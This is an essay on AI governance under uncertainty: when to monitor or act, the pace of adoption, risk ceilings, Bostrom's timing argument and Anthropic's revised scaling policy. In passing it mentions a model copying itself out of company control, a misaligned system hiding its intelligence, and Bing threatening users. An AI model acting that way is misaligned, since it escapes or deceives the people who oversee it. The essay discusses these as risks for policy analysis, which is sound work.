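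| Chance of a signal on a bad path (q) | Chance that a late response works (s) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10.0 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 1 | 13.6 | Act now |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 11.8 | Act now |

In the first row, the signal saves the government 5.4 compared with acting now, so it should pay up to 5.4 for the monitoring. Even a signal with no misses or false alarms would leave an expected cost of 2, so no monitoring could be worth more than 8.

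The break-even point is q = 0.6 because, at that value, the absence of a signal lowers the probability of a bad path to exactly 10 per cent. The loss from acting is a tenth of the loss from a bad outcome, so the government would then be indifferent between acting and doing nothing. If q is lower, the probability stays above 10 per cent even when no signal appears, so the government would act anyway. The signal then has no value, because it would not change the decision. The 13.6 in the third row is the government's average loss if it does nothing merely because no signal has appeared.

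The last row has the same good signal as the first but a less reliable response. With q at 0.9, waiting is better than acting now only if a late response works at least 70 per cent of the time. Even if a signal always appeared on a bad path, the response would have to work at least 64 per cent of the time. A government that expects to spend years negotiating after an alarm may therefore do better to act early, however good its monitoring is.

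This assumes that early action always works, but early measures rest on thin evidence and may be aimed at the wrong problem. If they work only 70 per cent of the time, the expected loss from acting now is 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 16, and waiting is again better at 11.8. Early action must work more than 91 per cent of the time for acting now to beat waiting in the last row. The best argument of people who fear premature regulation is that a later response may be slower but better aimed.

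Their case is also stronger if acting is expensive. If it costs 25 instead of 10, acting now is worse than doing nothing, which has an expected cost of 20. But if q is 0.5 and a late response always works, monitoring cuts the expected cost from 20 to 14.5. People who think strong measures would be too costly today therefore have a good reason to fund monitoring, unless they would reject the measures whatever it found.

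### Signals, responses and cheap early measures

Spending usually does the most good on whichever is weaker, the signal or the ability to respond to it, because each is of little use without the other. In the last row of the table, raising s by 0.1 saves 1.8, while raising q by 0.1 saves only 1.0. If q were 0.4 and s were 0.9, raising q by 0.1 would save 1.6, and raising s by 0.1 would save only 0.8.

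Whether to spend on monitoring or on faster responses depends on the danger. After the break-ins of 2026, people knew that AI agents had entered real computer systems, but governments responded slowly, so spending on faster responses would probably help most with such incidents. A gradual loss of human influence might go unnoticed, so the first need is for measurements that would reveal it, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

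Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations would respond together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then commitment stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if their own condition was met and they didn't act.

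Such a registry could help decision-makers agree sooner and might make them more willing to contribute. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes. He thinks seeing one another's plans would help, but expects companies to resist because firm commitments reduce their flexibility. A registry of vague promises would do little to help.

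Preparation also takes few resources compared with full action. Suppose that drafting laws and building technical controls adds a loss of 1 and raises the chance that a late response works from 0.6 to 0.9. With q at 0.9, the total loss is 7.4 for preparing and then waiting, 10 for acting now, and 11.8 for waiting unprepared.

A government can also take early action that is reversible. Suppose it pays 4 for a temporary measure that contains the danger while it watches for a signal. If a signal appears, it pays the other 6 to make the measure permanent. If none appears, it lets the measure lapse. With q at 0.9, this costs about 7.6, which is 2.4 less than committing to the full measure at the start. The saving is the quasi-option value of being able to repeal the measure, and a government that would never be willing to let the measure lapse would lose that saving.

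Tewari (2026), an investor, reaches a similar conclusion in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. He compares full deployment, waiting and a limited pilot, and in his model the pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Regulators could apply the same test to a trial of incident reporting with a few AI companies. The trial would teach regulators how to read the reports and which questions to ask, which they could not learn just by waiting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) likewise recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and to scale up their measures.

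Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such measures. They want governments to put resilience first, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They call several kinds of measure "no regret" because they would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something far more dangerous. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reports of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. Many of these would raise q or s, so people who expect a catastrophe should want them too.

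The agreement is limited, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want to make powerful AI widely available for defence, partly through openly released models. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend doing it cautiously while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so open release is the kind of irreversible step that the forest argument warns about.

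Governments underinvest even in measures that everyone accepts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes this partly to slow federal policymaking and partly to politicians finding it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large.

### When nobody knows the numbers

All these calculations use invented probabilities, and many people think that no better ones are available. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using p. In later work they extend the objection to the other quantities. They think nobody can reliably estimate the benefits that people would lose if AI were restricted, or even be sure that restrictions would reduce the danger. For example, limiting who can build powerful models might concentrate AI in a few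 companies and leave society with fewer defences, in which case acting early would increase the danger.

Researchers call it deep uncertainty when people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, and may not know all the possible outcomes or how a policy would affect them. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, points out that deep uncertainty can also undermine the case for waiting. Officials who postpone a decision "until we know more" assume that they lack facts and that the facts will arrive. But they may also be unsure what AI could make possible, how to define the problem, or what other people will do, and more facts may not settle these questions. She was writing about governments' own use of fairly narrow AI systems, but her point applies at least as well to the AI transition.

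Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed an alternative called Robust Decision Making. Analysts begin with several possible plans instead of a forecast. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of imagined futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They then look for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) adds that analysts should use many different models and work out the solutions with the public and decision-makers.

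The table applies this to the running example. Late responses work 60 per cent of the time without preparation and 90 per cent with it, preparation costs 1, and all values not shown are unchanged. A "loud" danger has q = 0.9 and a "quiet" one has q = 0.2.

| Plan | Loud danger, p = 0.2 | Quiet danger, p = 0.2 | Loud danger, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Wait unprepared | 11.8 | 18.8 | 1.5 |
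| Prepare and wait | 7.4 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| Do nothing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

Analysts can judge a plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for the same future. If they consider only the two loud futures, preparing and waiting is clearly the most robust choice, with a worst regret of 1.3, compared with 4.4 for waiting unprepared and 9.0 for acting now. But if they also include the quiet future, the worst regret for preparing and waiting rises to 8.6, and the three plans are almost equally good.

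So the result depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Leaving out the quiet danger has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this worry about the method in general, asking whether it seems sensible only because people tacitly rely on the probabilities it is meant to do without. They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough plan instead of looking for the best one, with robustness counted among its merits.

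These are serious objections to replacing probabilities with this method, but it is still useful for finding out which disagreements matter. In the table, people who disagree about whether p is 0.2 or 0.01 can both accept preparing and waiting if they expect the danger to be loud. If one of them expects a quiet danger, they will find it harder to agree on what to do, however long they argue about p. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of Metaculus, argues that forecasts can complement scenario planning, and that stating them as numbers lets others check who has been right.

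Both plans that rely on waiting do poorly against a quiet danger, because they depend on a signal that will probably never come. People who take that danger seriously have to either find a way to detect it or support acting before it can be detected.

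## How fast to proceed while still learning

A government that holds AI back until it has better evidence may never get some of that evidence, because people can learn certain things only by building more powerful systems or using existing ones more widely. Both can be dangerous. This limits the quasi-option value of waiting, which is the value of what can be learned by delaying an irreversible decision.

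Economists distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Researchers learn by waiting when they spend another year studying an existing model, or when a slow side effect has time to appear. People learn by doing when they install software in more hospitals, or train a larger model, and see what happens. Most evidence about AI comes from both, and the best pace depends heavily on how much comes from each.

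### Slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which people can learn whether a new technology will prove disastrous only by waiting. The technology improves faster than the old one and could replace it in every sector, but it may turn out to have uses so harmful that people would want to go back. If this happens, some of the sectors already using the technology will be unable to give it up. The longer it doesn't happen, the more confident people become that it never will.

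In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / [0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8].

This is about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The damage in each affected sector is between one and five times what the sector produces, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.

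The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also increases the possible damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay loses relatively little. By their formula, the faster-improving technology should enter its first sector sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but reach the last one later.

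The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. Part of the delay arises because the two technologies in the example start out equally good, so nobody gains by switching at first. The mathematics also works only if the technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 per cent here. Christiano expected growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above that limit.

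Their criticism of private firms depends less on these numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, and firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-made disinformation that badly harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, while letting firms in other sectors decide for themselves.

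The case for such slow adoption depends on how much people can learn about the technology without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast however few sectors use it. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use.

### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that harms appear only when people use AI. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so full use is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

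Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 35 per cent chance that AI is harmful. Using it throughout the economy brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but also does damage of 30 if it is harmful. One period of full use has an expected value of 10 − 0.35 × 30, or −0.5, so it would not be worthwhile on its own. But people also learn from that period whether AI is safe. If they can stop using AI, they will continue for a second period only if it is safe, which gives them a 65 per cent chance of gaining another 10. The expected total over the two periods is −0.5 + 6.5, or 6.

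If people can't stop, using AI more widely in the first period makes them likelier to discover the harm but leaves more of the economy stuck with it. Suppose a share x of the economy starts using AI and the rest follows if no harm appears. The expected total is then

−0.5 + 6.5x − 7x²,

which is highest when x is about 46 per cent. The table compares this with learning by waiting, assuming that people will know the answer by the second period whether or not they use AI.

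| How people learn | Whether they can stop using AI | Best share in the first period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By doing | Yes | 100% | 6.0 |
| By doing | No | 46% | 1.0 |
| By waiting | Either | 0% | 6.5 |

The benefits, damage and probability of harm are the same in every row, but the best share of the economy to start with ranges from none to all. People who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree completely about pace. Gans's result depends on how much use it takes to reveal a harm and whether people can undo that use.

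Gans's argument works well for a scheduling tool in a few hospitals, which can remove it if it causes trouble, but less well for harms too rare to appear in early use. He was mainly concerned with misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which people could survive and respond to. If the first visible harm is a bad outcome for the whole AI transition, nobody will be able to use what they learned.

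In Gans's model, people also respond as soon as they learn of the harm, whereas real institutions take time. In the earlier timing example, the signal came at month 6 and the response took 16 months, so it finished 4 months after the window closed at month 18. Suppose the signal and the end of the window each come at a fixed level of AI capability instead of a fixed date. Halving the pace of development then moves the signal to month 12 and the end of the window to month 36, so the response finishes at month 28, with 8 months to spare. Doubling the pace moves the signal to month 3 and the end of the window to month 9, so the response finishes 10 months late.

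Slower development can help even if people learn nothing by waiting, because it gives them more time to act on what they learn by doing. It would not help if the deadline for acting depended on something AI companies don't control, such as a rival country's progress.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together, so what people know depends on how far they have scaled up a technology and how much time has passed. A large medical trial lasting a month and a small one lasting ten years may each reveal something that the other can't. Later evidence can also change the meaning of earlier evidence. For example, a mild reaction in the first patients may look harmless until doctors see what happens to those patients years later.

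The technology in the model is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale increases the gain or the loss. Scale could mean how widely people use the technology or how far they develop it, and it can never fall. A firm chooses the scale and knows at least as much as the regulator. It will take more risk than society would want because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale they would choose if the decision were entirely theirs, given what they have learned so far. The firm may go up to the cap but no further, and it pays no tax for staying below it. For example, a regulator might let 5 per cent of hospitals use a diagnostic system in the first year, and raise the cap to 20 per cent in the second if patients do well. A firm that privately sees worrying results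 could stop at 3 per cent.

The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it will accept, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by the worst result it could produce for society across these possibilities. They prove in their first theorem that no policy, including taxes and more complicated rules, has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

The simpler half of the proof is that the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can beat the plan the regulator would choose if they controlled the technology themselves. The harder half is that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. The firm will stay below the limit only if it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open in case bad news comes. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society, society gains on average from any caution the firm thinks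 worthwhile.

By the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy that both has that guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it. This matters because firms may ignore a rule if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

The theorems show what form the rule should take but not how fast AI should go. To set the speed limit, a regulator needs a probability that the technology is harmful, an estimate of the gains and losses, and some idea of what future evidence will look like. The result therefore depends on how well the regulator can learn. If AI companies keep most of the evidence to themselves, the speed limit may still offer the best available guarantee, but it could be a poor one.

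Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly, that there is only one firm, and that the firm is never more cautious than society. They don't consider a foreign rival outside the regulator's reach. Their assumption that scale never falls fits an AI model that anyone can download, but a company can sometimes withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

People can also use the extra time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that an adaptive speed limit remains the best kind of policy if a harmful technology can become safe over time, even if this takes longer at larger scales. How much delay is worthwhile then also depends on how much safer people can make the technology each month.

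### A risk ceiling with a deadline

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to prepare ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for doing this within the United States:

- a temporary pause in improving the strongest models, with all computing power going to customers
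- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish
- a rule that companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
- a limit on the risk of an existential catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors

The group thinks the limit on risk would be the best option if a government implemented it well, because companies could then go faster whenever they found a safer way to do so. But it would take longer to prepare, companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use it to punish companies it disliked. The group also concedes that a risk of 1 per cent a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

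A government that slows its own companies also risks being overtaken. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than that year.

Gan measures risk as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would strike if it hadn't already. A constant hazard of h a month gives a probability of 1 − e^(−h) within the month. In his scenario, the most capable model has a hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody has done any safety research, or a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling on the hazard from three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 4.8 per cent.

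The unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If a company uses all its computing power for safety research, and that research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes about 2.9 months. The full reduction then takes at least 17.2 months, calculated from unrounded figures. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government can accept 12 months of delay, so the limit is 30 months.

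The research therefore fits if it is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were less than about 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive, the company could not keep both promises under any policy. The true threshold is higher, because at 57 per cent the research would leave the company no computing power to develop the model.

Gan then describes a plan that leaves some margin for error. For the first 12 months, the company does only safety research. Its computing power doubles every 6 months, so it has four times as much by the end of the year. It can then repeat its original development schedule, a year late, with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 per cent, he doesn't know whether any plan would work.

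At 69 per cent, the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed with the productivity he assumes. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would receive 13 per cent less value over five years.

The gap between 8 and 75 per cent rests on assumptions, so it is not evidence that such a plan would work. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which gave the first two "for the sake of example". The same example supposes that good regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a one-year pause and calculates that, to achieve it, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, but nobody has measured whether it does.

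Gan's calculation therefore depends on the productivity of safety research. His plan also depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker models still applies to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the plan fails even at the productivity he assumes. Researchers could roughly measure both quantities by planting known faults in several generations of models and recording how quickly they learn to remove those faults, though perhaps the results wouldn't apply to faults that nobody has thought of.

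If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, the minimum shares of computing power would then raise the total risk by about 5 percentage points.

A monthly ceiling also allows a large total risk to build up. A company that stayed exactly at this ceiling for 30 months would have a 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77 per cent, chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. A government could also limit the total risk over the whole period, which Gan mentions as an alternative, so that it wouldn't have to rely on a company staying that far below the ceiling.

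### Moving quickly and pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system with very advanced capabilities, then pause briefly to study it before using it fully.

He judges timing by the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure most diseases and stop ageing. He therefore compares developing it to a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

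(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended lives by only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In his simplest version, the best delay is

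(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent, with death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, too many people die while waiting for a small reduction in risk, and if it improves very quickly, most of the work is soon done.

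Bostrom also argues for a late pause because he expects safety research to speed up once the advanced system exists. Researchers can then test the system directly instead of guessing what it will be like, and can use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about a year, and much less after that. In many of his examples, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some it is worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach the pause sooner. Developers would launch the system sooner if it kept passing safety tests and later if it kept failing them.

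Bostrom's simplest calculations probably overstate the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population each year. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5 per cent, the rate that gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, although most people alive today are not close to death. At the actual rate, a year's pause would save more existing lives than it lost if it reduced the risk that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This holds even if a successful launch would have saved everyone who died during the pause.

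In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to the premise because he, like many people, cares about future generations, whose interests Bostrom leaves for later work. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone risks human extinction, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of it in exchange for a very long life.

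This objection considerably weakens the case for haste. Bostrom himself notes that, when future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. He also says his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. But the claim that safety research will go fastest once the advanced system exists doesn't depend on whose interests count. Someone who wanted to wait 50 years could still want to spend most of that time studying such a system.

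The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It thinks a slowdown is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research. But it warns that a government that plans to slow down later might change its mind. Bostrom thinks the best pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over its competitors, but he estimates that lead at only a few months. He also points out that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

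Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how reliable a planned later pause would have to be. He compares a one-year pause at the start of the 18 months with one at the best later moment. Starting later helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive as models advance and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. An immediate pause then cuts the risk from 75 to 30 per cent, while a pause starting in the tenth month cuts it to 27 per cent. Planning to pause later is therefore better than a certain immediate pause only if the later pause has at least a 94 per cent chance of happening. The required chance would be lower if research sped up as dramatically as Bostrom expects, so Bostrom's advice depends on the size of that speed-up and on whether people will actually stop.

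Stopping in time also requires recognising when to stop. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree AI has reached an important milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. If the threshold is hidden, nobody may notice it at all. Haggstrom thinks a misaligned system might hide how intelligent it was. He was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that everyone in Washington would know if AI equal to a country of geniuses existed.

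Even when a threshold is known, confirming that a model has crossed it can take too long. METR's view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one took nearly four months to become public. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger from proceeding at full speed comes in the last three months, so a similar delay could last through the whole period when the pause would have done the most good.

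The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether companies should slow down sharply now, but they all support trying moderate measures immediately. A government could start by requiring companies to use 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Auditors would learn how to check what the companies were doing, which would make a later pause quicker to start and harder to evade.

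## How much evidence should be needed before acting

A government needs much less evidence to justify making AI companies publish their safety research than to justify making them stop training new models. If the danger turns out not to be real, the publishing rule will have wasted some paperwork and computing power, while the halt in training may have delayed new medical treatments by years.

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent a share e of the loss L from a bad outcome. It is worth taking if the probability of a bad path is above C/(e × L). The table gives invented examples in which L is 100. Its last column is for someone who initially puts the probability at 1 per cent, and shows how many times as likely the evidence must be on a bad path as on a good one before they should support the measure.

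| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Probability needed | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 2 times |
| Stricter tests before release | 1 | 10% | 10% | 11 times |
| A halt to training the largest models | 25 | 80% | 31% | 45 times |

Someone who starts at a probability of 40 per cent already has reason to support each of the three measures. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough to act on, because they started from different probabilities or are considering different measures.

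They may also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses the argument if the evidence stays ambiguous. Much of the evidence about AI stays ambiguous, so what happens often depends on who bears that burden.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, made a more careful version of this argument. They wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before responding with policies that are hard to reverse.

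Casper and colleagues agree that policymakers need evidence, but they object that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers can easily count a model's openly offensive outputs, but subtler biases are harder to measure, so they get less attention. There is also no data on accidents that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

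AI companies also carry out or pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues point out that the article by the seventeen researchers did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks.

The demand for more evidence has a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic steps. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay and later regretted it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

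These cases are a good reason to ask who gains from waiting, but a poor guide to how high the standard of proof should be, because in each of them the people giving the warning turned out to be right. Anyone setting a standard also has to count the false alarms. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

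Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which doesn't depend on history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance about the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information.

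Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, have outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. By the researchers' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, setting up a national institute. California and New York have since passed laws that make leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

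Unless rules require companies to document their risks, they have a reason not to write their worries down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a possible design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer may read it to a jury. If every company has to document its risks, none can protect itself by keeping quiet.

Companies reply that process rules can lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept this, but answer that it would happen because the information produced by the process rules had persuaded somebody. That is a fair answer if the information is accurate, but a regulator might also tighten the rules for a much worse reason, such as being flooded with reports about trivial faults.

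The two camps have moved closer together. In 2025 many of the seventeen researchers, joined by several new colleagues and disclosing their company ties, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues want nearly all of this too. The two camps still disagree about how much evidence should be needed before a rule stops a company from doing something. The seventeen had suggested a blueprint for matching possible findings to policy responses in advance, and Transformer noted that this closely resembles the if-then commitments that people worried about catastrophe had been proposing.

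### If-then commitments

Karnofsky described the method in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator names a tripwire, his term for a capability that would make a model dangerous, and specifies the protections that must be in place once a model has it. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model that could advise someone with a college education, but no special expertise, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent. Once a model reached this tripwire, the developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists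 would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could do neither should not even keep the model.

Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because they only have to agree on what to do in each case, not on who is right. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect strong protections then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect to give up little beyond the cost of testing.

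The ideal test would give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead have volunteers attempt similar but harmless laboratory work, though this is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. To be safe, a developer can act when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

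Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, so governments would eventually have to enforce the promises. Until then, a company might include an escape clause that let it drop its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. He also thought the method suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, so it offers little help against a gradual loss of human influence.

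### How Anthropic's thresholds fared

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of protections that became stricter as models became more capable, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

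The policy had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its third level of protections, which include software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this without proof that its models were dangerous. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had applied the stricter protections as a precaution in cases of doubt.

On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise to pause. It explained that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time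 they finished.

Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its uncertainty made its case weak, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter protections alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

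Many people who had relied on the promise were angry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewriting, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed for the possibility that rivals wouldn't follow similar rules. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself in a way it couldn't later undo. In a comment below his post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was such a commitment.

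Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the change but later accepted it. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. They preferred the third choice, which was to drop the promise and say why. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been so burdensome.

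They also say a leading company that stopped would have given a credible sign that it thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would have much less effect. This is a real loss for anyone hoping for a clear signal, though perhaps a small one if Anthropic was never likely to pause.

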